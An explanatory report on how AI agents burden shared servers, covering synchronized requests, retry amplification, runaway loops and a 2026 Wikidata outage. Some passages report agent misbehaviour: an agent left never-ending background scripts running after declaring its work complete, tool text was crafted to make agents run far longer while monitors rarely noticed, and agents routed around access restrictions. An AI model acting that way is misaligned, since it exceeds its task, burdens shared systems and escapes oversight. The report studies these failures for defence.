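Agents that start together are likely to send their first requests together. A lead agent often starts all of its helpers in a single response, and most of them begin by searching. They usually run on the same model with similar instructions, so they often send similar queries and get similar results. People looking for the same thing start at different times and read at different speeds, so their requests are more spread out.

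Requests therefore spike at the start. The 1,000 tasks from the first example use 20,000 helpers, which send 600,000 requests in total. Spread evenly over five minutes, that would be 2,000 requests a second. But if every helper sends its first request in the same second, the system receives 20,000 in that second. This could happen if many people schedule an agent for nine o'clock, or if a news story prompts thousands of people to ask the same question.

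If the first requests are all for the same page, a cache can handle much of the spike, provided the page is already stored or a lock like OpenAI's lets only one request fetch it. Later, the helpers follow different links to pages that few others read, so there are fewer requests per second but each takes more work.

This account of synchronised demand is mostly reasoning, and the available measurements support only parts of it. *Semantics Delivery Network* found that ten domains accounted for 34% of a sample of live search results, which suggests that agents use many of the same sites. As the paper notes, this does not establish that they request the same pages. Chang and colleagues recorded traffic in which different users' agents repeated each other's searches, but a ten-minute cache caught only about a third of the repeats, so most were not simultaneous. Helpers within one task probably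 send their requests much closer together in time, though these traces do not show it.

### The search of DNA databases

A single task can be very large. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a search by AI agents through 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new versions of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) covers the same work.

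The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input and took 949 agent sessions, according to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026). The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that the researchers prompted around 950 agents. Constantin, whose account is more detailed, writes that the team gave Claude one research brief and the agents opened new tasks as they went, so most of the 949 sessions came from those tasks.

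As far as anyone has reported, the sessions did not all run at once. An average of about 44 started per hour. If each had lasted half an hour, an average of 22 would have been running at the same time, by Little's law. The number of sessions is also a poor guide to the number of database requests, since one session can send thousands of queries, or hardly any if it is only reviewing another agent's work.

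Constantin's account of the search doesn't mention overload or say whether the agents queried a public service or a private copy of the data. Even a very heavy search of a private copy would not have slowed down other researchers. At least one agent also searched the scientific literature, which more likely involved a shared system, but there is no count of those requests. The case is evidence that one brief can keep agents busy for most of a day, but not that they harmed a database.

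Anthropic argued in June 2026 that biological databases should be designed for agents as large-scale users. Its main concern was accuracy. Agents that retrieved virus sequences from a public database made too many mistakes until a research team gave them a dedicated retrieval tool, which raised accuracy to nearly 100%. Such a tool might also reduce load, because an agent that gets the right records on the first try has less reason to keep searching.

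### Whether agents replace human page views

Some of the 600 requests in the historian's task may replace requests the historian would otherwise have made. Without the agent, the historian might have spent a week in the same archives and opened many of the same pages, and the browser would also have loaded images and scripts that a text-only tool skips. For a quick question, an agent may read two pages where a person would have clicked through eight. If so, a site with many agent visits could have a lower total load.

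A rough formula shows when this would be true. Let *a* be the number of pages the agent reads, *c* the work each read causes compared with a human page view, *h* the number of pages a person would have viewed for the same task, and *s* the share of agent tasks that people would otherwise have done themselves. The average change in load per task, measured in human page views, is

*ac* − *sh*

Suppose people would have done half of the tasks anyway, and an agent's read puts the same load on the system as a person's page view. If a person would view eight pages to answer a quick question, agents replace an average of four views per question. An agent that reads two pages therefore reduces the load by two views. If a person would view 200 pages for the historian's question, the agent's 600 reads replace an average of 100 views, a net increase of 500.

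Chang and colleagues' traces give an idea of *a* for two applications. A site's owner could estimate *c* by recording processor time and cache misses for each request, provided the agents identify themselves. Researchers could find *h* by watching people do the same tasks by hand. Estimating *s* is hardest, because nobody records the research that people would have done without an agent.

An experiment could measure the net effect of agents on load without estimating these quantities separately. A university could give a research agent to a randomly chosen half of the staff who use its library database and compare the total load from each half over a few months, counting both browsers and agents. Internet-wide traffic figures can't be used for this comparison because they don't include the human visits that agents replaced. The university would also need to record the load second by second,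 because agents could reduce the monthly total and still overload the database for a minute and a half.

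## How retries deepen an overload

The historian's task takes 600 page reads if every read succeeds. Some reads will fail, and software that reads over a network usually retries them.

One retry makes sense after a brief fault. Suppose a server drops 1% of requests at random, perhaps because one of its machines is restarting. Retrying each failed read once cuts the share that fail from 1% to 0.01% and adds only 1% to the server's load. But an overloaded server fails requests because it has too many of them, and each retry adds another. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, calls retries "selfish" because a client that retries takes more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success.

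Programmers can retry reads more freely than writes, because a repeated lookup just returns the record again, while a repeated payment may charge a customer twice. According to *Retrying HTTP Requests* (Nottingham, 2016), many clients and some proxies between client and server automatically resend GET requests that fail. Read-only access therefore removes the usual reason to be careful with retries.

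### The expected number of attempts

Let *p* be the probability that an attempt fails, and *n* the largest number of attempts the software makes. It always makes the first attempt. It makes a second only if the first fails, which has probability *p*, and a third only if both fail, which has probability *p*². The expected number of attempts is therefore

1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − pⁿ) / (1 − p)

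With up to three attempts, the results are:

| Chance that an attempt fails | Mean number of attempts | Calls that succeed in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 99.9999% |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 87.5% |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 27.1% |

(Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, count retries instead of attempts, so their version of the formula gives 1.875 for three retries at *p* = 0.5.)

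The formula assumes that *p* stays the same however many retries arrive, which is reasonable for a random network fault. But in an overload, retries raise the load, which raises *p*, which causes more retries. Google gives an example of a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and rejects the rest. Clients send it 10,100 a second, so it rejects 100. The clients retry those a second later, so the server receives 10,200 requests and rejects 200. A second after that, it receives 10,300.

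The clients in Google's example make up to ten attempts per request. If every attempt has the same chance of acceptance, demand that was 1% above the server's capacity grows to about 27,000 attempts a second, or 2.7 times capacity, before leveling off. At that level, 63% of attempts fail, and 100 requests a second fail all ten attempts, which matches the original excess.

### Retries at several layers

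A request from an agent often passes through several layers of software, and each may have its own retry rule. Suppose the agent calls a client library, which sends the request through a gateway (a server that passes traffic on to other systems). If the server is down, the gateway tries three times and reports a failure. The library then calls the gateway twice more, and the agent calls the library twice more. One intended read has become

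3 × 3 × 3 = 27 attempts

Engineers call this retry amplification. If all 600 of the historian's reads failed and were retried this way, the server would receive 16,200 requests. Google describes a stack in which three layers make four attempts each, turning one request into 64. The Amazon Builders' Library describes one in which five layers make three attempts each, turning one request into 243.

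These totals are maximums, because the layers stop as soon as one attempt succeeds. The 27 attempts therefore behave like a single series, and the formula applies with *n* = 27. If half of all attempts fail, the mean is 2.0 attempts, barely more than the 1.75 for a single layer. If 90% fail, the mean is 9.4, and if 99% fail, it is about 24. So extra layers add little load during a moderate fault and the most when the server is close to collapse.

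Retries may also amplify load less in real systems than formulas predict. Mehan and Saluja simulated a chain of five services, each running at half its capacity, with up to three retries per call. Their worst scenario was a network fault that made 60% of requests fail in three of the services. Their formula predicted 10.3 times the normal load, but the simulated load peaked at only 1.34 times normal, mainly because full queues dropped the excess. Even this modest increase reduced the share of requests that succeeded from 55.4% without retries to 41.5% with them, because retries took queue slots from new requests and often had no chance of succeeding.

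### Overloads that outlast their cause

A metastable failure is an overload that continues after its trigger has gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, introduced a general framework for these failures, which engineers already knew by names like "retry storm" and "death spiral". In their account, a system under fairly high load can be vulnerable without showing any symptoms. A trigger, such as a surge in traffic, then overloads it, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded. Brooker (2021) thought the paper was important but said it overstated its novelty, since the problem was already well known in control engineering and operations research.

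*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) uses a small simulation to show how retries can sustain an overload. The server can process 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Its queue holds up to 150 requests. Clients that get no answer within five seconds retry, up to five times. After five minutes of normal traffic, the researchers raised the rate to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to 5. The server did not recover in the remaining half hour, although new requests were arriving at only half the rate it could process.

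The cause is the length of the queue. A full queue holds 150 requests, which take the server 15 seconds to work through at 10 requests a second. A request that joins the back gets its answer about ten seconds after the client has stopped waiting, so the server is working at full speed on results nobody uses. Each new request also leads to as many as six attempts, so 5 requests a second can become 30, which keeps the queue full. When the researchers limited the queue to 35 requests, the longest wait was about 3.5 seconds, clients got their answers in time, and the server recovered.

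*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition under which a system always recovers once the trigger is gone. The system's normal load must be below its capacity divided by the largest possible amplification. If retries are the only source of amplification and clients make up to three attempts, a server that can handle 100 requests a second is safe below 33. If three layers turn one call into 27 attempts, it is safe only below 3.7, and if there is no cap on retries, it is not safe at any load.

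A system above that level won't necessarily fail, and engineers often run systems above it on purpose because spare capacity costs money. For example, a database that can handle 300 requests a second can support 3,000 with a cache that answers 90% of them. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle.

Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, most of which they found by searching hundreds of public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of these failures. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable. Engineers' mistakes and hidden software bugs contributed to about 45% of the failures studied, and surges in load to about 35%. Outages most often lasted between 4 and 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. Engineers reduced the load directly in over 55% of cases,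 for instance by refusing requests.

This sample of real incidents has limits. Companies mostly publish reports about severe outages, and many reports lacked detail, so the researchers had to judge for themselves which failures were metastable. The outages with known dates happened between 2011 and 2021, before AI agents were in common use, but they show what retries can do to a large system, whatever program sends them.

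### What agents do after a failed call

Ordinary retry code sends the same request again and gives up after a fixed number of attempts. An agent can take a different action after each failure, and some of those actions put more load on the server than a plain retry.

The model may reword a query after it times out. Suppose the historian's agent searches for "mathematicians who left Vienna in 1938", gets a timeout, and then searches for "Austrian mathematicians in exile". A cache that matches exact wording has no stored answer for the new query, and software that looks for duplicates doesn't recognise it as a repeat. The client library also treats it as a new call with a full set of attempts. The server may still be working on the first search when the second arrives.

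There is some evidence that agents vary their calls in this way. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials with six models and introduced one fault, such as a timeout or a missing tool, into most of them. Up to 22.2% of trials then included a run of at least three calls to one tool, but agents rarely repeated a call exactly. Some of these calls may have been ordinary next steps in the task, so the rate of rewording is probably lower.

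An agent that gets an error may also try another route to the same data. An archive might offer the same records through a website, a programming interface and a search page that all use one database. If the agent tries all three, the database receives three requests. Tests of agents sometimes reward this kind of persistence. In one task in *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026), a weather service temporarily restricts data for Seattle, and the ideal response is to try nearby cities first and then other regions. That is sensible there because, according to the error message, other regions are accessible. But if a server's owner had restricted one kind of request to reduce the load, an agent with the same habit would try to get around the restriction and send several requests instead of one.

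However, agents sometimes retry too little. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested how open models respond to tool errors. Some of the errors were temporary, such as dropped connections and rate limits, and the right response was to repeat the call. Five of the six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters did so in at most 37% of these cases, and one never did. An agent that gives up puts less load on the server, although its user may get no answer.

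Very small models seem to have the opposite problem. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that the probability of repeating a failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54 once the call and its error were in the model's prompt. Most of the effect came from the text of the call, which the models tended to copy. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the models that people use for research. But stronger models can get stuck as well. In the *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), agents rarely filled their context windows, and when they did, it was mostly because they kept calling a failing tool.

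Small changes in presentation can also affect whether a model retries. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a list of possible actions after a timeout. Two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4, chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when retrying was listed first. An operator who relies on the model's judgement therefore can't be sure how many retries a server will receive.

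There is little evidence on how agents handle 429 ("Too Many Requests") replies. *PALADIN* (2025), a project that trained agents to recover from tool failures, lists the correct response as obeying the Retry-After field or backing off, so developers can train agents to do this. Woo and colleagues grouped rate limits with other temporary errors, and Kraishan did not test them. These studies measured what the agent did or whether it finished its task, but not the load on the server, so the claim that agents make overloads worse than ordinary retry code does is based mostly on reasoning.

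A single agent that does its own retries is fairly slow, because a model usually takes a few seconds to produce its next tool call, whereas a library can retry within milliseconds. This delay limits the load, but it helps much less when twenty helpers or a thousand users' agents encounter the same fault.

### Backoff, random delay and Retry-After

Backoff means waiting longer after each failed attempt before trying again. In exponential backoff the wait doubles each time, for example from one second to two, four and eight. This gives a server time to recover from a short fault.

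Backoff works badly if every client follows the same schedule. Suppose the 20,000 helpers from the earlier example all send a request in the same second and all get an error. If each waits exactly one second, the server receives 20,000 requests again. If each waits a random time between zero and 20 seconds, it receives about 1,000 a second. Engineers call this random delay "jitter". *FailureAtlas* (2026) simulates the problem with 100 agents that switch at once to a model provider that accepts 15 requests a minute. Even with no wasted attempts, the provider would need almost seven minutes to serve them all. Agents that retry together at fixed intervals use up the limit again and again.

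Programmers often don't randomise the delay between retries. Mehan and Saluja examined 113 retry configurations in 23 popular Python projects. Only one randomised its delay, and 31% retried with no delay. The sample is small, and a single project supplied 23 of the configurations. It also covers only settings in the projects' own code, while some widely used libraries randomise delays by default. The standard retry mode in Amazon's developer kits, for example, uses exponential backoff with jitter and limits retries, according to AWS's *Retry behavior*.

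Backoff postpones retries but doesn't remove them. In a long overload, every client eventually reaches its maximum wait and keeps retrying at that interval, so the Amazon Builders' Library recommends also limiting the number of attempts. Even that may not be enough, because the retries that lowered the success rate in Mehan and Saluja's simulation already had exponential backoff, jitter and a limit of three.

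A server can specify how long clients should wait by including a Retry-After field in a 429 or 503 ("Service Unavailable") reply, as http.dev's *Retry-After* explains. Clients should still add a random delay, because those given the same wait will otherwise all retry at once. In an agent, the tool's code should do the waiting, because a model that receives the error has to keep itself from retrying until the wait is over, usually without a clock.

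### Retrying at one layer, within a budget

Retrying at only one layer avoids the 27 attempts. Google lets only the layer directly above the overloaded server retry. If its retries fail, that layer returns an error that means "overloaded; don't retry", and the layers above it don't retry. For an agent, the tool's code could make up to three attempts and then return a message to the model that the server is overloaded and that it should not try again.

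A shared proxy, a program through which all the agents send their requests, can do the same for many agents. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes one built after three of 11 programming agents running at once on a single Anthropic account failed with connection errors. The proxy limits how many requests are in progress, follows Retry-After and retries with backoff and jitter, so most errors never reach the agents. In simulated tests with ten or more agents, 72–100% of them failed without the proxy and 0–18% with it. In a replay of the original incident, 82% of the agents still failed when the proxy limited simultaneous requests but did not retry. These tests suggest that retries are useful when one program controls all of them, although the shared system was the model provider's interface, not a database.

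A retry budget limits retries as a share of all traffic. Google allows each request up to three attempts, but a client may retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. If a service rejects most requests, the three-attempt limit alone would let traffic nearly triple, while the budget keeps the increase to about 10%.

Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second, and refusing a request takes a tenth as much work as answering one. Clients want to make 200 requests a second. Once the traffic has settled, and if every attempt has the same chance of success, the results are:

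| Retry policy | Requests received per second | Answered per second | Refused per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 200 | 89 | 111 |
| Up to three attempts, no budget | 546 | 50 | 496 |
| Retries held to 10% of original requests | 220 | 87 | 133 |

Without a budget, the server spends half its capacity on refusals, and clients get 50 answers a second. With the budget, they get 89, only about two fewer than if they never retried. The budget also allows enough retries for ordinary faults. If clients make 50 requests a second and 1% fail at random, they need about one retry every two seconds, and the budget allows five a second.

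Retry budgets need some adjustment for agents. A helper that reads 30 pages could retry only three times under a 10% budget, which may be too few on an unreliable network. Some software therefore adds a minimum. *Retry Budgets* (Oliver, 2016) reports that Finagle, a networking library, allows retries of 20% of requests plus at least 10 a second. That minimum suits a busy service with a few clients, but if each of the historian's twenty helpers had its own, together they could send 200 retries a second, twice what the server in the example can answer. A single 10% budget for the whole task would allow 60 retries across the 600 reads, however many helpers share them.

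The software also has to recognise a retry, which is difficult if the model rewords its queries. One solution is to ignore the wording and deduct from the retry budget for every call to a server that has just returned an overload error. Some of those calls will be new queries, so the agent will sometimes have to wait even though it hasn't repeated anything. That is reasonable during an overload, because a new query adds as much load as a repeated one.

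## How runaway loops start and why they continue

A runaway loop is a cycle of actions that an agent repeats without making progress because nothing in the program stops it. Retry limits count repeats of a failed call, so they don't stop an agent whose calls succeed but bring it no closer to finishing.

A long run is not necessarily a runaway loop. The search of DNA databases ran for most of a day, but it kept finding new candidates. An agent that rereads the same three pages wastes some requests, but that isn't a runaway loop either if a step limit stops it.

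A runaway loop is harder to tell apart from a slow search while the agent is still running. An agent that has found nothing in 200 archives may find the answer in the next one. Its operator could check whether the last fifty reads added anything the task needs, but a slow search of difficult material can also go fifty reads without a result. The owner of the archive knows even less, because the requests look the same either way.

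An agent's loop continues by default until the model produces a final message and the program accepts it, so anything that prevents either step keeps the agent running.

### Output that never passes a check

Other software often has to read what a model writes. A parser converts the text into structured data and fails if the format is wrong. A validator then checks whether the content is acceptable. If either rejects the output, the program usually prompts the model again.

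*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces such a loop in LiteRAG, an open-source project. The program asks a model for a plan and passes the answer to a parser. If parsing fails, the program ignores the error and asks for another plan. It also asks again if it rejects a plan that parsed successfully. It sets no limit on attempts, time or tokens.

Retrying probably usually ends after two or three attempts, since a model rarely writes exactly the same thing twice. It becomes a runaway loop when every attempt fails for the same reason, for example because the validator requires a date of birth that the source doesn't give.

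Each round of these loops can also use more tokens than the last. When the model returns an empty answer, a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA adds "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again. If the prompt starts at 2,000 tokens and grows by 500 each round, the model processes 42,500 tokens in the first ten rounds and about 2.7 million in the first hundred, which is about 63 times as many. Filling the context window may end the loop, unless the program shortens the history and continues.

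A similar failure happened during real work. *SPOQ* (Carbowitz and Kumar, 2026) describes a system that runs many programming agents in parallel. During an update to a monitoring dashboard, one agent ran the same package installation command more than 100 times. The package was already installed, but the agent didn't recognise this and kept trying. It used about $15 worth of tokens before anyone noticed.

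Carbowitz and Kumar add that ten or more agents failing like this could cost over $100 an hour. That figure is an extrapolation, and they don't say how long the original loop lasted, so it is hard to check.

### Searches for something that does not exist

Suppose the historian asks for a mathematician's obituary, and no newspaper ever printed one. The agent searches an archive and gets no results, which could mean that there is no obituary or that the agent searched for the wrong thing. So it tries another spelling of the name, a wider range of years, a German newspaper, and then a different archive. Each step is reasonable, but no number of empty results can prove that the obituary doesn't exist, so the agent has to stop at some point without proof.

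Early versions of Anthropic's research system had this problem. It could get worse if the agent's software shortens the history and leaves out the failed searches, because the model may then repeat them all.

Hou and colleagues found code in Bisheng, another open-source project, that would allow an endless search. The program calls a model, and if the model requests a web search, the program adds the request and a reply to the conversation and calls the model again. This continues until the model stops requesting searches, with no cap on the number of searches and no timeout. They found this by analysing the code and don't report that it ever ran out of control.

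Endless searches are probably the worst kind of loop for the system being read. Every round sends it at least one request, and each new wording is likely to miss the cache. Searches that find nothing can also take the most work. Without a suitable index, a database looking for the first matching record can stop as soon as it finds one, but it has to read the entire table if there is none.

### Agents that keep replying to each other

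Two agents can keep each other busy without searching for anything. For example, one agent asks another to check a summary. The second asks what the summary is for, the first explains and asks whether that helps, and the second suggests changes and asks for a new version. People usually let such a conversation drop, but the software forwards each message and calls the other model, so even a "thank you" can trigger another reply.

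Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied runaway loops in *Agents of Chaos* after a false alarm. Twenty researchers were testing a group of agents when two of the agents seemed to get stuck replying to each other, and the owner panicked and shut one down. In fact, a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep them going. The researchers then tried to cause a real loop on purpose.

In one experiment, researchers told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The conversation lasted at least nine days and had used about 60,000 tokens by the time the researchers wrote their paper. They don't report the cost, but at typical prices this many tokens would cost a few dollars at most. The agents used under 300 tokens an hour on average, so a loop can run for more than a week and still cost very little.

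It is also debatable whether this was a runaway loop. The agents had instructions to keep replying, and their output included a protocol for coordinating their work. But nobody had asked for a protocol, and the task had no end point.

In another attempt, which may be more worrying, the researchers asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor whether that file went out of date. Ash wrote two background scripts that would run forever, reported that the setup was complete and moved on. Scripts like these need no further calls to a model, so they add nothing to the token bill and can run much faster than an agent that has to generate each action. Ash's scripts only used files on the agent's own server, but if an agent wrote a similar script to check a public website for changes, the requests could continue long after the agent had finished its task.

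Not every attempt to start a loop worked. When the researchers asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, it waited about three minutes, concluded that the files were stable and stopped.

Long conversations also happen when nobody is trying to cause them. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes two agents that ran a small office shop, one as shopkeeper and the other as chief executive. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two had been chatting all night, with messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually reduced this with firmer instructions. *Project Vend* doesn't give the cost of these conversations.

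R&D World reports a more expensive case, in which a journalist named Ratliff joked to his agents about a company offsite. The agents exchanged over 150 messages in two hours to plan it and used $30 in credits before he shut them down. At that rate, nine days of messages would cost $3,240, roughly a thousand times what the conversation between Ash and Flux cost.

The most widely repeated story about such a loop has much weaker support. Two agents supposedly asked each other for clarification for 11 days while the bill rose to $47,000. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes the story to GetOnStack, a company developing a product to prevent such failures, and warns that the company's account is promotional. The weekly costs in that account ($127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400) add up to $25,658, not $47,000.

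Later versions sound more certain. Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, repeats the same weekly costs and writes that the total "is real". Goryachev (2026), in *When Two AI Agents Talk to Each Other for Eleven Days*, calls the loop "a real documented incident". The loop may well have happened, but the story is not good evidence of what loops cost, even when other blogs repeat it, because it is promotional and unverified and its numbers don't add up.

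### Loops without limits in published code

Hou and colleagues looked for loops systematically with static analysis, which examines code without running it. Ordinary static analysis tools can find a loop written out in the code, but the loops in agent programs are often not explicit. A developer may register a search tool in one file, connect it to a model in another, and rely on a framework (a library for building agents) to pass results back and forth between them.

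The tool IAL-Scan first translates a Python program built with any of eight popular frameworks into a common description of its model calls, tool calls, stored messages, exits and limits. It then draws a graph of which steps can lead to which others, including connections that the framework makes in the background. A group of steps that can lead back to itself is a possible loop.

Most loops in agent programs are harmless, so the tool keeps only those that an agent can reach and that involve costly actions or a growing store of data. It then checks whether each loop has a limit that covers the whole cycle. For example, a program might limit an agent to ten steps per run but restart it until a second model approves the result, which leaves the number of runs unlimited. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit, because the model may never produce that output.

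The researchers ran the tool on 6,549 projects containing 33.4 million lines of code. It found 340 possible loops in 264 projects. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then filtered out cases that seemed harmless, which left 74. Two of the researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 68 of the 74 (91.9%), in 47 projects. The other six loops did have limits, but in places where the tool couldn't recognise them, such as a framework's default settings.

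The confirmed failures fall into six groups:

| What can repeat without a limit | Failures |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error or rejected output | 17 |
| Tool calls | 16 |
| Conversations between agents | 14 |
| Workflow steps that lead back to earlier steps | 9 |
| Messages that start the agent again | 7 |
| Agents that other agents start or evaluate | 5 |

All 68 confirmed cases lacked an effective limit, since this was a requirement for confirmation. In 28 cases a tool's results could trigger another retry, and in 26 the program relied on the model to end the loop. Mainstream frameworks already offer step limits, but developers leave them out, disable them or apply them to the wrong part of the loop.

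The study found these faults in code but doesn't show that any of them caused an outage. It didn't measure how often the loops run away in use, and a program with no limit may still finish normally almost every time. Projects needed only one star on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to be included, so some may have hardly any users.

The precision figure also doesn't measure how many faults the tool missed. To get some idea of that number, the researchers had GPT-5.5 look for loops, once through the coding agent Codex and once by reading files directly. They reviewed 239 additional locations flagged by these methods and found seven real failures that IAL-Scan had missed.

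The figure of 68 out of 75 faults covers only the 264 projects where the tool had already found a possible loop, so it doesn't measure the share of all faults the tool finds. Of the 68 confirmed failures, Codex missed 18 and the direct reading missed 45. The filter was also inconsistent, keeping only 64 and 60 of the 68 in two repeat runs. A better estimate would require people to check a random sample of the other 6,285 projects by hand.

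Even a perfect version of this tool would miss some runaway behaviour. For example, it would classify a hopeless search with a limit of 10,000 steps as safe, because the code has a limit.

### Text that prolongs an agent's work

The content an agent reads can also affect how long it keeps going. Many online calendars have a "next month" link on every page, and an agent looking for an event that isn't listed could follow these links for a very long time. Someone could also prolong a run deliberately, because tool results go into the same prompt as the user's request. They could write text that makes the task seem unfinished and leads the model to take more steps.

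In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested six models in a simulator, using tools whose text they had altered to prolong the work. The models wrote between about 65 and 658 times as many tokens per query as they did with the unaltered tools. On one set of tasks, Llama 3.3 70B's average rose from 260 tokens to 81,830.

The agents usually still gave the right answer. In that test, Llama both did the extra work and completed the task in 96.2% of cases, compared with a normal success rate of 98.1%. A user who checked only the answers would have little reason to suspect a problem, and standard filters and monitors rarely detected the extra work.

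The multiples are so large partly because the original tasks were tiny. The 658-fold increase was from 87 tokens to 57,255, and a task that normally takes 10,000 tokens might not grow nearly as much. The altered tools also eventually returned the answer and let the agent finish, so these were not runaway loops in the strict sense. Whoever pays for the model bears most of the cost in such a case. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether text from one source can make an agent overload a different source, although the same weakness might allow it.

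### When a loop harms the system being read

Whether a loop affects a shared system depends on which step repeats. Suppose an agent fetches a record from a database once, then rewrites its answer a hundred times to satisfy a parser. The database receives one request, but it would receive a hundred if the program started over and fetched the record each time. Two agents that keep chatting with each other use model capacity and a messaging service, but they don't add load to an archive unless one of them starts looking things up there.

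Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 failures and judged from the code that 65 could increase the bill for model calls, while only five could use up an outside tool's rate limit. The count of five may understate the risk to shared systems, since a small server can slow down well before requests reach its rate limit, or may not have one. Still, the counts suggest that the operator's budget is usually the first thing at risk.

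A single loop of lightweight reads rarely causes problems for other users. An agent that sends a request every five seconds makes 17,280 requests a day. Even when the server from the queueing example is at 90% capacity, this adds only about 2 milliseconds to the mean time per request.

A loop is more dangerous when its queries are slow or when many copies of the agent run at once. Suppose an agent keeps sending queries that take ten seconds each, and its model takes five seconds to choose the next one. The agent keeps one of the server's workers busy two-thirds of the time, so sixty such agents would be enough to occupy all 40 workers in the earlier example. If the fault is in a popular product, this could happen suddenly, because one missing source or changed data format can trigger the same loop for many customers at once.

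An operator's budget will eventually stop most loops that call a model, but it may not protect the system being read. A $100 budget runs out after 666 steps if each step costs 15 cents, but it allows 100,000 steps if a cheaper model brings the cost down to a tenth of a cent.

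## The Wikidata Query Service outage of May 2026

People use the Wikidata Query Service, a free public search service for the facts in Wikidata, for lookups like the historian's forty thousand birthplaces. Over almost four days in May 2026, automated queries overloaded it. Many users got no answer or an outdated one, and bots that edit Wikidata had to slow down or stop. Whoever sent the queries had only read access to the service, as all public users do.

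### How the service works

Wikidata stores facts as short statements, for example that Kurt Gödel was born in Brno. Users of the query service write their queries in SPARQL, a language for searching linked data. They can ask for every mathematician who was born in Vienna and died in the United States. Answering such a query can require the database to follow a great many links.

The service searches copies of Wikidata, which are separate from the database that editors write to. Servers in two data centres, in Virginia and Texas, hold these copies in a database program called Blazegraph. When someone edits Wikidata, a program called the updater passes the change on to the copies. Engineers call the delay between an edit and its arrival in a copy "lag". A server with 20 hours of lag gives answers based on Wikidata as it was 20 hours earlier.

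Each server therefore has to answer queries and apply updates with the same processor, memory and disks.

### Four days in May

Wikimedia's incident report dates the outage from 15:10 UTC on Thursday 7 May to 13:50 on Monday 11 May, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill, and Wikipedia's Donors Are Paying* (2026). That is 94 hours and 40 minutes. At the peak, half of all outside requests timed out, and six servers were returning data more than 20 hours old. The engineers' working notes on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's bug tracker, describe the same events but don't include those two figures.

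By 17:00 on Thursday, the whole Virginia data centre was lagging, while the Texas data centre was unaffected. The engineers found a group of scrapers (programs that copy data in bulk) and limited their requests. Fewer queries timed out after that, but the lag kept growing.

At 09:44 on Friday, the engineers took the Virginia servers out of public use to let them catch up on updates. They put the servers back at 10:51, and the lag soon began to rise again. The engineers then applied strict rate limits worldwide to the clients whose queries were timing out most often.

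The outage continued over the weekend despite these limits. On Monday the engineers searched the service's own logs and found a scraper they had missed. Once they blocked it, timeouts returned to their usual level. They took the lagging servers out of use again until each had caught up. When they wrote their summary that day, fewer than 5% of queries were failing.

The outage was therefore probably not a metastable failure, the kind of overload that continues after its trigger is gone. It lasted four days mainly because the scraper kept sending queries and nobody had found it.

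### How reading blocked writing

The query service had a rate limiter that turned clients away when they used too much of the database's capacity, and it treated the updater like any other client. When Blazegraph became overloaded, answers slowed, and the rate limiter also refused the updater's changes with the same 429 ("Too Many Requests") reply that a scraper would get.

A server falls an hour further behind for every hour it accepts no updates. Six servers were missing more than 20 hours of edits.

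The lag then triggered a protection called maxlag, which slowed editing on Wikidata itself. A bot that supports maxlag sends the maximum lag it will accept with each request. If the lag is higher, Wikidata refuses the request and returns a wait time. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Pywikibot reports maxlag retry error* shows how this works in Pywikibot, a library for writing such bots. By default, Pywikibot sets maxlag to 5 seconds and retries up to 15 times, with increasing waits. During an earlier overload in March, one bot that was only trying to connect waited 15 times, for almost two and a half minutes in total, and then stopped.

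Reading blocked the updater and many bots, but people could still edit by hand. The library's developers explain that humans have priority under heavy load because rejecting their edits would waste their time.

Maxlag makes sense when edits cause the lag, because if bots edit less, the updater has fewer changes to pass on and the copies can catch up. In May, reads were the main cause, so slowing the bots did not reduce the load from scrapers. Maxlag also restrained only the bots whose operators had agreed to use it. One bot owner complained that other editors kept asking for a fix, even though the bots were crashing because they followed the rules.

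Some editors blamed the lag on QuickStatements 3.0, a bulk-editing tool. Their suspicion was reasonable, because one user had just started a large import with it and most edits at the time were coming through it. Its developer also said that it ignored the waiting times Wikidata sent with its refusals, because some were as long as six hours. It used its own exponential backoff instead.

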